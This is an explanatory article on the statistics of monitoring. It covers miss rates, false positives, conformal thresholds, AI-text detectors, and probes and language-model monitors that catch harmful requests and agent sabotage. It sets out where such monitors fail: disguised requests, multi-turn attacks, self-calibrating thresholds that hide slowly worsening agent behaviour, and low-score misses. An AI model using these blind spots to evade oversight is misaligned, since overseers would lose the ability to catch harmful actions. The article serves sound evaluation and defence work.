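Suppose a monitor flags 40 of 10,000 harmless actions and misses 10 of 50 harmful ones. Its estimated false positive rate is 0.4% and its estimated miss rate is 20%, but another sample would give different numbers. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of samples. The Wilson interval, a standard formula, gives about 0.3% to 0.5% for the false positive rate and about 11% to 33% for the miss rate. Anthropic's published miss rate for auto mode also comes from a small sample.

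Uncertainty about the miss rate affects how much we can infer from a monitor's silence more than how much we can infer from a flag. If the false positive rate is 0.4%, a flag multiplies the odds of harm by between 167 and 222 across the miss rate's interval. Silence divides the odds by about 9 at the low end of that interval but by only about 3 at the high end. More data would narrow the interval, but only in proportion to the square root of the sample size. Estimating a 20% miss rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 250 harmful cases, and halving that margin takes about 1,000.

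A simpler calculation applies when a test produces no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the overseer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below roughly 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains how drug safety specialists use this "rule of three" for side effects that never appeared in a trial.

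In Epoch AI's test, two detectors flagged none of 495 human passages. Their true false positive rates could still be as high as 0.6%, or 60 false accusations per 10,000 honest essays. Showing that a false positive rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 human passages with no flags. If only 50 of a detector's test passages came from non-native speakers and it flagged none of them, its false positive rate for that group could still be as high as about 6%. Similarly, a monitor that catches all 20 attacks in a test could still miss about 14% of such attacks.

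### Misses that nobody looks for

Reviewers can't count a monitor's misses from its records if they read only flagged sessions. Every harmful session they confirm is one that the monitor caught, so its recall appears to be 100%. Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It arises in medicine because doctors usually reserve the definitive test, such as a biopsy, for patients whose screening result was positive.

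Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients who have a scan for cancer:

| | Patients | Have a biopsy | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal scan | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal scan | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%. But only a tenth of the patients with normal scans had a biopsy, so the 5 cancers found there represent about 50. Correcting for unbiopsied patients also raises the number of cancers caught from 50 to about 67, so the corrected recall is 67 out of 117, or 57%. The same correction lowers the false positive rate from 42% to 9%. The scan therefore misses many cancers and raises few false alarms, the opposite of what the raw figures suggest.

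The correction assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, those who had a biopsy are typical of the rest. The corrected figure is also very sensitive to chance. If the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found two cancers, the corrected recall would be 77%, but with one cancer it would be 87%. Cronin and Vickers also examine a published study of a cervical cancer test, which found no misses and reported a corrected recall of 100%. They calculate that one miss would have reduced that to 70%.

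### Audits and planted cases

The direct remedy is to audit a random sample of unflagged cases, but this takes a lot of work when harm is rare. Consider monitor A from the previous section, which misses 20 of the 100 harmful actions in each million. Suppose an auditor reads 3,000 of its unflagged actions and finds nothing wrong. By the rule of three, up to one unflagged action in 1,000 could be harmful. That would mean about 1,000 misses per million actions, against 80 catches, so the audit does not rule out a recall as low as 7%.

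Only one in 50,000 of A's unflagged actions is harmful. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor would need to read about 150,000 of them, which would take 5,000 hours at two minutes each. If 1% of all actions were harmful, reading about 1,500 unflagged actions would be enough.

Auditors can improve these odds by reading more of the actions that scored just below the threshold. To keep the estimate unbiased, they weight each miss by the inverse of its chance of selection. If half of A's 20 misses were among the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged actions, auditing 3,000 of those at random would find three misses on average. Misses with very low scores would still be almost impossible to find.

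Planting test cases takes far less work than auditing. An overseer can insert 250 staged attacks into the traffic and count how many the monitor flags, which gives the miss rate to within about 5 percentage points. The result applies only to attacks like the staged ones, and it doesn't measure how much real misconduct there is. Planted cases are the better way to measure the miss rate on known kinds of misconduct, but audits are still necessary because they can reveal kinds that nobody thought to plant.

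### Setting a threshold from a calibration set

To guarantee a false positive rate, an overseer can run the monitor on a sample of harmless cases, called a calibration set, and set the threshold near the top of their scores. Conformal methods specify exactly where to set it.

Suppose the calibration set has 999 harmless cases and the target false positive rate is 1%. The monitor flags a new case only if it scores above the tenth-highest calibration score. If the new case is harmless and comes from the same population, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 1% chance of ranking in the top ten and being flagged. This holds for any monitor and any distribution of scores, as long as the cases are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely.

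The guarantee doesn't cover recall. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) calibrated several email classifiers on 2,000 legitimate emails with a target false positive rate of 1%. When Claude Sonnet 4 scored the emails, replacing an ordinary threshold with the conformal one reduced the false positive rate from 4.0% to 0.8%, but it also reduced recall from 93.8% to 87.5%. With GPT-4o, recall fell from 88.7% to 56.4%, because the model used only ten distinct scores and the threshold had to jump from one to the next. Averaging GPT-4o's scores over three runs made them finer and raised recall to 73.2%.

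The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so any one set can give a higher error rate. *How Short Is Too Short?* (Janga and Zhan, 2026) calibrates AI-text detectors separately for each text length. Over 300 random splits of the data, the false positive rate averaged exactly the 5% target, but individual splits mostly gave between 3% and 7%. Bista and colleagues recommend using at least 1,000 legitimate examples.

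A stricter method limits the risk that an unlucky calibration set makes the threshold too low. Suppose the overseer sets the threshold at the highest of m harmless scores. The true false positive rate exceeds 5% only if none of the m cases came from the top 5% of harmless scores, which has a chance of 0.95^m. That chance drops below 5% when m reaches 59, the minimum Gao gives for 95% confidence in a 5% limit. A 1% limit needs 299 cases at the same confidence. The cases must be independent tasks or sessions, not steps within one task. One of Gao's benchmarks had only 23 independent harmless cases for calibration, too few to support even a 10% limit.

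### The CRC Monitor

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply conformal calibration to a language model's output as the model writes it. A second model, the verifier, rates the safety of the output after each step. Their CRC Monitor (for "conformal risk control") raises an alarm the first time this rating falls below a threshold. A higher threshold therefore means more alarms, the reverse of the usual arrangement. The method chooses the highest threshold that satisfies:

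(false alarms in calibration + 1) / (safe outputs in calibration + 1) ≤ chosen limit

With 99 safe outputs and a 5% limit, the threshold may cause at most four false alarms in calibration. The limit applies to whole outputs, not single steps, as in *E-valuator*, the method for detecting failing agent runs.

The researchers tested the monitor on mathematical solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B, and on two datasets of harmful exchanges. False alarms stayed within the chosen limit on average, but recall varied widely. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a news summary of the paper, gives the results at a 20% limit:

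| Task | Recall of CRC Monitor | Recall of *E-valuator* |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions by Mistral-7B | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% |
| Harmful outputs, FineHarm dataset | 99.5% | about the same |
| Harmful conversations, Anthropic red-teaming dataset | 32% | 54% |

The verifier for FineHarm had been trained on that dataset, while a general safety classifier, Llama Guard, rated the red-teaming conversations. *E-valuator* uses the whole history of ratings and caught more of those conversations, but it usually raised the alarm later. The quality of the ratings mattered more than the calibration. At a limit of about 30%, recall fell from over 90% to around 50% when Schirmer and colleagues replaced the verifier for Mistral's solutions with Mistral's own confidence in its words.

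The same method can limit misses instead, and Schirmer and colleagues know of no earlier language-model monitor with such a guarantee. By their formula, the guarantee requires at least 19 confirmed unsafe outputs for a 5% limit on misses and at least 99 for a 1% limit. In their tests, a low limit on misses led to many false alarms.

### When the population changes

If the harmless cases change after calibration, a new case is no longer equally likely to fall at any rank, so the guarantee no longer holds. Bista and colleagues show that if the old and new populations differ by d in total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability they give to any event), the limit rises by d. A difference of 5 percentage points turns a 1% guarantee into a 6% one. In their tests, a threshold set for a 1% false positive rate on legitimate emails from one source gave 2.1% on emails from another.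 Gao's thresholds for a 10% limit gave error rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on test cases from an agent benchmark.

A change in the mix of cases can by itself change the false positive rate. Janga and Zhan found that one threshold, calibrated on passages from several sources, flagged 13.2% of human-written passages from Wikipedia and 0.8% of those from a news dataset. The guarantee held for the mixture as a whole, but it would have given a Wikipedia author little protection against being wrongly flagged.

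*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which studies agents' tool calls, found that a fixed threshold broke its limit more often as the shift grew. The paper suggests measuring the shift and recalibrating when it is large. Some monitors instead adjust their thresholds continuously to keep the alarm rate constant. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) proves that this can hide a slow-growing fault. If an agent's behaviour gradually worsens, its scores rise, the threshold rises with them, and the alarm rate stays exactly on target.

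The guarantee on the false positive rate still holds if the harmful cases change. For example, if attackers learn to disguise their requests, the false positive rate stays within its limit while recall falls sharply.

### Estimating how common misconduct is

Sometimes an overseer wants to know how common misconduct is, without needing to identify each case. The flag rate is a biased answer because it includes false positives and leaves out misses. If s is the true share of harmful cases, then:

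flag rate = s × recall + (1 − s) × false positive rate

Solving for s gives the correction, which epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

s = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

If a monitor flags 6% of sessions, with a false positive rate of 1% and a recall of 80%, the true share of sessions that should be flagged is (6 − 1)/(80 − 1), or about 6.3%. The false positives and missed cases nearly cancel out. The same happened in *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), which checked add-on "skills" for AI agents for security vulnerabilities. Its classifier flagged 26.1% of the skills, and the corrected share was 26.5%.

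*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how to include the uncertainty in both error rates. Suppose the 6% comes from 10,000 sessions, the false positive rate from another 10,000 and the recall from only 50 harmful cases. A simple version of the paper's method gives an interval of about 5.2% to 7.4%, so even a rough estimate of the miss rate can be good enough for estimating a total.

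The correction becomes unstable when the true share is close to the false positive rate or below it. Most flags are then false positives, so a small error in that rate changes the answer greatly:

| Actual false positive rate | True share if the monitor flags 6% | True share if it flags 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 6.9% | 1.3% |
| 1.0% | 6.3% | 0.6% |
| 1.5% | 5.7% | 0% |
| 2.0% | 5.1% | −0.6% |

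A negative share is impossible, and means that at least one of the inputs is wrong.

This problem undermined a 2020 survey of Covid-19 antibodies in Santa Clara County, California. Of 3,330 people tested, 50 were positive, or 1.5%. After adjusting for demographics, the survey estimated that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had been infected. But the test had given two false positives among 401 people known to be uninfected, so its false positive rate could have been from about 0.1% to 1.8%, and at the top of that range all 50 positives could have been false. *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (Gelman and Carpenter, 2020) accounted for this uncertainty and obtained an interval of 0% to 1.8% for the infection rate.

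Replacing negative estimates with zero introduces another bias. In simulations, *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) found that this made estimates too high on average when the true share was at most 5% and the false positive rate was at least 5%. A better option is to find a subset where the harm is more common. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searches police crash reports for rare cases involving pregnancy, applies the correction only to a subset where apparent cases are about 1,000 times as frequent.

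Low recall also makes the correction unstable, because the formula then divides by a small number. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studies a language model that checked customer transactions handled by AI agents and caught about a fifth of the kinds of defect. By the paper's calculation, if such a monitor flagged 10% of cases, the true share of defective cases could be anywhere from 29% to 56%. If it flagged none, the overseer would need human reviews to put any limit on that share.

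Researchers disagree about when an overseer can reuse error rates measured elsewhere. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of positive cases changes, provided the error rates stay the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a judge's error rates can differ greatly even between two models answering the same questions. When Mistral Large graded biology answers, the gap between its recall and its false positive rate was 38 percentage points for one model's answers and 9 for another's. Correcting both models' scores with the error rates measured on one model's answers led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. An overseer comparing misconduct by two agents should therefore measure the monitor's error rates separately for each.

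## Experiments on AI-text detectors

AI-text detectors are easier to test than most monitors because researchers can have a language model write thousands of positive cases. Test results range from almost no errors to false positives on almost every human text. Most of the variation comes from what counted as AI-written, how long the texts were, which language model wrote the AI texts, and who wrote the human ones.

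### How detectors score a text

One type of detector runs the text through a language model and records the probability the model gave to each token. The simplest version, log-likelihood, averages the logarithms of these probabilities:

score = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token given the tokens before it. Language models mostly generate probable tokens, so a high average suggests AI writing, but plain or conventional human prose scores high too. Newer versions try to correct for this. Fast-DetectGPT compares the actual tokens with others the model might have generated at the same points, and Binoculars compares the predictions of two related models.

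The other type is a trained classifier. Developers train a small pretrained language model, often RoBERTa, on texts labeled as human or AI. It can learn any difference between the two sets, including irrelevant ones. Before training their own detectors for *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had to remove one such difference. Their human-written abstracts came from a database that used straight quotation marks, while the language models' rewrites had curved ones.

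### Recall at a 1% false positive rate

Like many researchers, Perrone and Romano set each detector's threshold so that it flags 1% of human texts, and then report its recall. They chose a strict limit because false accusations are harmful, though 1% is only a convention. Using the same limit for every detector also makes their results comparable, since their raw scores follow different scales.

Perrone and Romano's benchmark starts from 1,800 human texts of 150 to 500 words, taken from news articles, stories and web pages. For each one, four small language models wrote a new text on the same topic and rewrote both the human text and their own. The table gives recall at a 1% false positive rate, with the AUROC for rewritten human text in the last column.

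| Detector | New AI text | AI text, rewritten by the same model | Human text, rewritten by AI | AUROC, rewritten human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 91% | 78% | 31% | 0.87 |
| Binoculars | 94% | 83% | 15% | 0.67 |
| RADAR (trained classifier) | 67% | 65% | 12% | 0.60 |
| RoBERTa-Defense (trained classifier) | 2% | 2% | 3% | 0.59 |
| BERT-Defense (trained classifier) | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% | 0.45 |

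Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.87 but missed more than two-thirds of the rewritten human texts at a 1% false positive rate. Most of the rewritten texts scored above most human texts, but not above the few highest-scoring human texts that determine the threshold. In this benchmark, the detectors with almost no recall also had AUROCs close to or below chance, so either measure would have shown that they performed poorly.

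Having a model rewrite its own text did little to hide that text from the detectors, so AI rewriting alone does not explain the low recall on AI-rewritten human drafts. Those drafts may have kept some human structure, but the models also changed them more than they changed their own texts, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The recall figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers set each threshold on the same human texts they used in the test. With 600 human texts per comparison, the threshold for a 1% false positive rate depends on about six of them.

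### Commercial detectors under a cap

Commercial detectors do much better on text that a model wrote outright. Jabarian and Imas tested three of them and an open RoBERTa classifier on 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020, in six genres including novels and restaurant reviews. They also had four language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, write passages of similar length and content.

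Chicago Booth's *How Institutions Can Avoid Making False Claims of AI Use* compares AI-text detectors under a fixed limit on the false positive rate, which it calls a policy cap. At a cap of 0.5%, only Pangram still caught nearly all the AI text. Originality.ai came second, and the RoBERTa classifier became useless.

Jabarian and Imas also found the threshold for each detector and genre that gave the largest gap between recall and false positive rate. With these thresholds, they report that Pangram flagged at most 0.8% of human passages and missed at most 2% of AI passages in any genre. The corresponding maximums for GPTZero were 2.4% and 7%. The RoBERTa classifier flagged between 31% and 78% of human passages.

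Tuning thresholds on the test passages makes every detector look more accurate than it would be in use. Pangram's best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels, and few users would know to adjust it this way. The tuning probably matters little for longer texts, since Pangram also made almost no errors on them at fixed thresholds. The small number of passages in some genres is a bigger weakness. There were only 100 human restaurant reviews, so even a detector that flagged none of them could have an actual false positive rate of 3%, six times the cap.

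### When a person and a model both contribute

Jabarian and Imas suggest that a strict cap on false positives suits education because a detector would then be unlikely to flag light AI assistance, such as grammar correction. Later experiments cast doubt on this, at least for assistance that goes beyond grammar.

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on abstracts of academic papers. Neither detector flagged any of 306 originals from 2013 to 2015. The researchers then asked Gemini 3 Flash to write new abstracts from the articles, and separately to improve the prose of the authors' own abstracts. Pangram flagged 97% of the new abstracts and 64% of the improved ones, while GPTZero flagged 84% and 38%. Both detectors would have met any cap on false positives for unedited human writing, but they flagged many abstracts whose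 content came entirely from the authors.

Raising Pangram's threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 barely helped. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the share of improved abstracts that Pangram flagged fell from 85% to 80%. The instruction allowed Gemini to rewrite freely, so these figures don't show what happens when a model only corrects grammar.

Lighter edits can also have large effects. In *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text*, Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2025) collected 400 human-written Arabic articles. Originality.ai flagged 8% of them as AI-written, and 88% after Mistral or Gemma 3 had polished them at a 10% setting.

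In these tests, a model edited a finished text in one go, but people who write with a model usually go back and forth with it. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, recorded this process by giving 99 people a text editor with a built-in language model and logging every insertion and deletion. They kept 362 texts, 95 of them written without AI. On average, about half of a text's tokens came from a model, and the text switched between human and AI wording 23 times.

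With these logs, the researchers could apply different definitions of AI writing to the same texts. The false positive rate depended heavily on the definition:

| What counts as AI-written | GPTZero | Pangram |
|---|---|---|
| A document with at least half its tokens from a model | 11.5% | 15.5% |
| A sentence with at least half its tokens from a model | 18.1% | 33.5% |
| Such a sentence, unless the writer had only asked for polishing | 54.3% | 60.1% |

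The 11.5% and 15.5% are false positive rates for a set of documents that included partly AI-written texts, not just purely human ones. The published scores imply that about 148 documents counted as human, which means that roughly 53 of them contained some AI writing. GPTZero flagged 17 of the 148 and Pangram flagged 23, so every false positive could have been a mixed text. Both products can also label a text as mixed, and the researchers counted that label as a verdict of AI. Some of the false positives may therefore have correctly identified texts that a person and a model had both contributed to.

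Seven of the eight open detectors flagged at least 95% of the documents that counted as human. One of the seven, log-rank, uses each token's position in the model's list of likely next tokens. Its AUROC on the same texts was 0.83, so it ranked documents fairly well, but its threshold was far too low for this kind of writing.

### Short texts and abstention

A threshold that works on long texts can produce too many false positives or too many false negatives on short ones, depending on the detector. Janga and Zhan tested passages of 10 to 200 tokens from Wikipedia, news articles and Amazon reviews, with AI text from two small models. They first set each detector's threshold for a 5% false positive rate on 200-token passages and applied it to every length. They then set a separate threshold for each length, again for a 5% false positive rate, and measured recall.

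| Tokens | False positives, Binoculars (200-token threshold) | False positives, log-likelihood (200-token threshold) | Recall, Binoculars (own threshold) | Recall, log-likelihood (own threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.4% | 1.0% | 10.5% | 3.7% |
| 50 | 16.7% | 3.5% | 21.6% | 9.7% |
| 100 | 19.1% | 3.4% | 29.3% | 20.8% |
| 200 | 6.8% | 5.8% | 59.1% | 36.3% |

Binoculars became far too quick to flag because averages over few tokens vary more. (Ten coin tosses come up at least 70% heads much more often than 200 tosses do.) Its average score for human text was the same at every length, but the scores of short passages were more spread out, so more of them passed the threshold. If scores follow a normal distribution, the false positive rate at length n is:

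1 − Φ(z × √(n / n₀))

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x, and n₀ is the length used to set the threshold. The constant z is 1.64 for a 5% target and 2.33 for a 1% target. For a 10-token passage and a threshold set at 200 tokens, the formula gives a rate of 36%. The measured rate was a little lower because the scores of short passages varied less than the formula assumes. With a 1% target, the rate would be 5% at half of n₀ and 12% at a quarter.

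Log-likelihood scores also spread out as passages got shorter, but their average fell too, from −3.46 at 200 tokens to −5.48 at 10 for human passages. The first words of a passage are hard to predict because there is little context before them, and they make up most of a short passage. Almost all short passages therefore scored below the threshold, whether a human or an AI wrote them.

Setting a threshold for each text length, by the conformal method described earlier, corrects the false positive rate, but a short text may still contain too little evidence to identify AI writing. At 10 tokens, log-likelihood caught 3.7% of AI passages while flagging about 5% of human ones, so its flags were no evidence of AI writing. A flag from Binoculars multiplied the odds of AI writing by about 2 at 10 tokens and by about 12 at 200. Janga and Zhan show that the length a detector needs scales with the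 inverse square of the average gap per token between human and AI scores, so a gap half as large requires four times as much text. They estimate that log-likelihood would need about 1,100 tokens to reach 80% recall.

The system therefore has a third output, meaning that the text is too short to judge. The user chooses a minimum acceptable recall, and the system estimates the recall at each length from sample AI texts. If even the upper end of the confidence interval is below the minimum, the system abstains on all texts of that length. It abstained at every length tested when the minimum was 80%, and when the minimum was 50% it gave verdicts only with the Binoculars detector on 200-token texts.

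If a detector can't abstain on short texts, a 20-token survey answer that no detector could classify may get the same "human" verdict as a long essay with a very low score. Because the abstention rule considers only a text's length, the limit on false positives still holds for the texts the detector does judge. Abstaining on borderline scores, however, removes the hardest cases and makes the published error rates look better. Anyone comparing detectors that do this also needs to know how often each one abstains. Dycke and colleagues avoided the problem by counting GPTZero's abstentions on uncertain sentences as errors.

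The minimum useful text length depends on the detector. In Jabarian and Imas's tests, Pangram still performed well on passages of under 50 words, but GPTZero and Originality.ai did not.

### Detectors and new language models

A detector can also fail because people start using a new language model. To measure this, Nakajima and Mizuno took 4,000 abstracts published in a scientific journal between 2009 and 2018. They had 23 language model versions reduce each abstract to its key points and write it out again. The versions came from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba and were released between June 2023 and August 2026. They then trained RoBERTa classifiers on various combinations of versions, setting each classifier's threshold to flag 1% of human-written abstracts.

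Classifiers trained on the version they were judging had a median recall of 99.9%. Classifiers trained only on a vendor's earlier versions had recall above 85% for 18 of 20 versions, but recall was 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model. Classifiers trained on the three newest OpenAI versions caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites, so a classifier can lose the ability to detect older models if developers replace its old training data with new data.

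An editor might not notice such a failure. The false positive rate stays at 1% because human writing hasn't changed, and the number of flags falls, just as it would if authors had stopped using AI. Nakajima and Mizuno suggest comparing the vocabulary of each new version with that of earlier ones, which requires only a sample of the new version's rewrites. Detection carried over less well between versions whose word frequencies differed more (rank correlation −0.85). GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer differed most from their vendors' earlier versions.

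The researchers also tried two ways of covering all 23 versions at once. In the first, they ran 23 classifiers and flagged an abstract if any of them did. This caught 98.6% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites and a higher share of every other version's, but it also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. If the classifiers' errors had been independent, this false positive rate would have been about 21% (1 − 0.99^23). The classifiers evidently made many of their mistakes on the same abstracts, but not enough to keep the total near 1%.

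In the second, they trained one classifier on a mixture of all 23 versions. It flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed 34% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, even though it had trained on some of them. A stricter threshold for the 23 classifiers as a group was the best compromise. It lowered the false positive rate to about that of the single classifier while missing about one in six of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

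Pangram, which some journals and conferences use for screening, also made very few false positives in this experiment, flagging one of 5,000 human abstracts. Its miss rate ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer and was not significantly related to the model's release date. The vendor retired the tested version of Pangram in September 2026, so current miss rates may differ. Later versions will have the same problem with any new model whose vocabulary is unfamiliar.

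### Errors concentrated in groups

A detector can have a low average false positive rate but a high rate for one group. Suppose a detector flags 0.5% of honest essays, and one honest writer in ten is a non-native English speaker. If all the false positives fall on non-native speakers, the false positive rate for that group is 5%.

The best-known evidence of such a gap is now old. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of these essays but almost none of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. At least one detector flagged 98% of the TOEFL essays, and all seven flagged 20%. If the detectors had erred independently, all seven would have flagged at most about 3%. The essays they all flagged had especially predictable wording, so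 agreement between these detectors did little to confirm AI use.

The two sets of essays also differed in topic, task and the writers' ages, so language background may not explain the whole gap. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin later reported that its detector showed a significant gap only for texts under 300 words, the company's recommended minimum. A gap remains in some newer tests. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a study by Stowe and colleagues in which essays by learners of English were labeled as AI more often across sixteen systems.

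*Style as a Confound* used a much larger sample but had no native-speaker group for comparison. It tested 13 open detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers wrote between 2018 and 2022, before ChatGPT was in wide use. Binoculars flagged 0.0% of them, Fast-DetectGPT 25%, RADAR 88% and log-rank 100%. The study used each detector's standard settings and included no AI texts, so it doesn't show how much recall Binoculars loses to keep its false positive rate low.

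If non-native phrasing were the main cause of these false positives, editing by a native speaker should reduce them. It did for one trained classifier, MAGE, whose rate fell from 17% to 8%. But Fast-DetectGPT's rate rose from 25% to 32%. An institution therefore can't assume that every detector treats non-native writers alike, or that sending them to an editor will protect them. (One of the study's authors works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.)

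Pangram's results also vary by academic field. Among the abstracts from 2023 to 2025 that Karr and colleagues collected, it flagged 2% of those in chemistry and 27% of those in theology. Nobody knows which of these abstracts were written with AI, so the gap may reflect greater AI use by theologians rather than more false positives. In Nakajima and Mizuno's test, Pangram missed 45% of rewritten abstracts in the health sciences and 27% in the social sciences. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* mentions anecdotal evidence that both people and detectors may mistake autistic writers' style for AI writing.

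### Are detectors accurate enough to act on?

The best commercial detectors are accurate enough for some decisions about whether a model supplied the wording of a fairly long English text. On Nakajima and Mizuno's abstracts, Pangram's false positive rate was 0.02%, with a 95% confidence interval up to 0.11%. Pangram missed rewrites by Muse-Glimmer most often, but even for that model, and with a false positive rate of 0.11%, a flag would multiply the odds of AI rewriting by about 180. If 5% of submitted abstracts were Muse-Glimmer rewrites, at least about 90% of the flags would be correct.

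The absence of a flag was much less reliable. It divided the odds of rewriting by about 15 for GPT-5 but by only 1.25 for Muse-Glimmer. A journal that used Pangram to certify abstracts as human-written would wrongly certify most of those rewritten with Muse-Glimmer, even if their authors hadn't tried to fool the detector.

The same flag is weak evidence if the rule permits AI editing and forbids only ghostwriting. In Karr and colleagues' test on the older abstracts, a Pangram flag multiplied the odds of ghostwriting versus editing by only about 1.5, and a GPTZero flag multiplied them by about 2.2. A flag could justify asking the author for drafts and a revision history, as Karr and colleagues recommend, but not a finding of misconduct.

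These calculations use published scientific abstracts, which are more polished and uniform than most student work. An institution would need to know the detector's false positive rate on short essays by learners of English before treating a flag on one as strong evidence. A plagiarism checker can show the accused writer the passage it matched, but an AI-text detector gives only a score and a verdict, which neither the writer nor the institution can check against a source.

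## Experiments on probes and language-model monitors

Probes and language-model monitors are used to detect harmful requests, lies and sabotage. Real examples of these are much harder to collect than AI-written prose, so most experiments use requests that experts wrote for the purpose, or misconduct that researchers told an agent to commit.

### How a probe turns many scores into one

A linear probe's learned weights give each token a score s. A prompt of n tokens produces n scores, and the probe has to combine them before anyone can compare the result with a threshold. Kramár and colleagues tested several ways of doing this, including:

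- mean: (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n
- attention: a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + aₙsₙ, where the weights a add up to 1 and the probe learns which tokens deserve more weight
- maximum over windows: the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens

Suppose that harmful tokens score 5, harmless ones score −1, and a prompt contains 100 harmful tokens. If it also contains 100 harmless ones, the mean score is 2. If it contains 999,900 harmless ones, the mean is −0.9994, almost the same as a harmless prompt's score of −1. An attention probe that gives each harmful token 1,000 times the weight of a harmless one scores the short prompt at about 5 and the long one at about −0.5, because the long prompt has so many harmless tokens that their total weight is still larger. The highest ten-token average is 5 in both cases.

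Most of the probes in the study were more elaborate. They first passed the activations through a small neural network, then ran several of these calculations (called heads) in parallel and added the results. The design the researchers chose for further tests also used attention weights inside each ten-token window.

### How a language model gives a verdict

The simplest language-model monitor reads instructions followed by the prompt and answers yes or no, so it has no threshold to adjust. Kramár and colleagues tried nine sets of instructions and found that when the monitor missed fewer attacks, it raised more false alarms. No set beat the original on both measures, so rewriting the instructions worked much like moving a threshold, but with less control.

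Storf and colleagues instead ask the monitor to reason about an agent's transcript and then give a suspicion score from 1 to 10. These scores performed significantly better than yes-or-no verdicts at low false positive rates. A ten-point scale still allows only a few thresholds, the same problem that greatly reduced GPT-4o's recall in the email tests.

A finer score is the probability that the monitor assigns to the word "unsafe" as its verdict. This score can also fail when the threshold is set to allow very few false positives. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) tested one reasoning monitor, gpt-oss-safeguard. Its scores bunched so close to 1 that the threshold for 1% false positives was within a hundred-millionth of 1. Numerical noise then changed the monitor's verdict on 17% to 25% of requests from one run to the next, so Karne had to take a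 majority vote over three runs.

### The weights behind Gemini's misuse probes

Kramár and colleagues trained each type of cyberattack probe for Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 times from different random starting points and kept the copy that did best on validation data. The weighted error that they minimised to set the threshold has three parts:

| Error | Weight |
|---|---|
| False positive rate on ordinary prompts | 50 |
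| Miss rate on attacks | 5 |
| False positive rate on harmless lookalikes | 2 |

The lookalikes are legitimate security questions, such as how a well-known data breach happened. The researchers accepted an occasional false alarm on these but wanted almost none on ordinary prompts. According to the paper's list of datasets, the validation data contained only ordinary prompts and short attacks, so the weight of 2 affected how the finished monitors ranked but not their thresholds.

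The weights of 50 and 5 apply to error rates, not numbers of errors, so they reflect how common each kind of prompt is as well as how much each error matters. Under the cost rule from the theory section, they set the bar at 10, so a flag is worthwhile if it multiplies the odds of an attack by more than 10. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, this bar implies that a missed attack is about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, even though the false positive rate has the larger weight.

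The selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary prompts and 6.7% of lookalikes (harmless security questions), and missed 8.6% of short attacks. A flag therefore multiplies the odds of an attack by about 130 if the alternative is an ordinary prompt, but by only about 14 if the alternative is a lookalike. This makes it much weaker evidence against a security engineer than against someone who rarely asks about security. The factor of 14 is rough. The published percentages fit 10 false alarms among 149 lookalikes, which gives the 6.7% rate a 95% interval of about 4% to 12%.

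An earlier version of the study gave misses a weight of 1, which raises the bar to 50. The same probe design then had a very different profile:

| | Misses weighted 5 | Misses weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Lookalikes flagged | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 16.7% |
| Long attacks missed | 3.0% | 10.0% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 26.3% | 39.4% |

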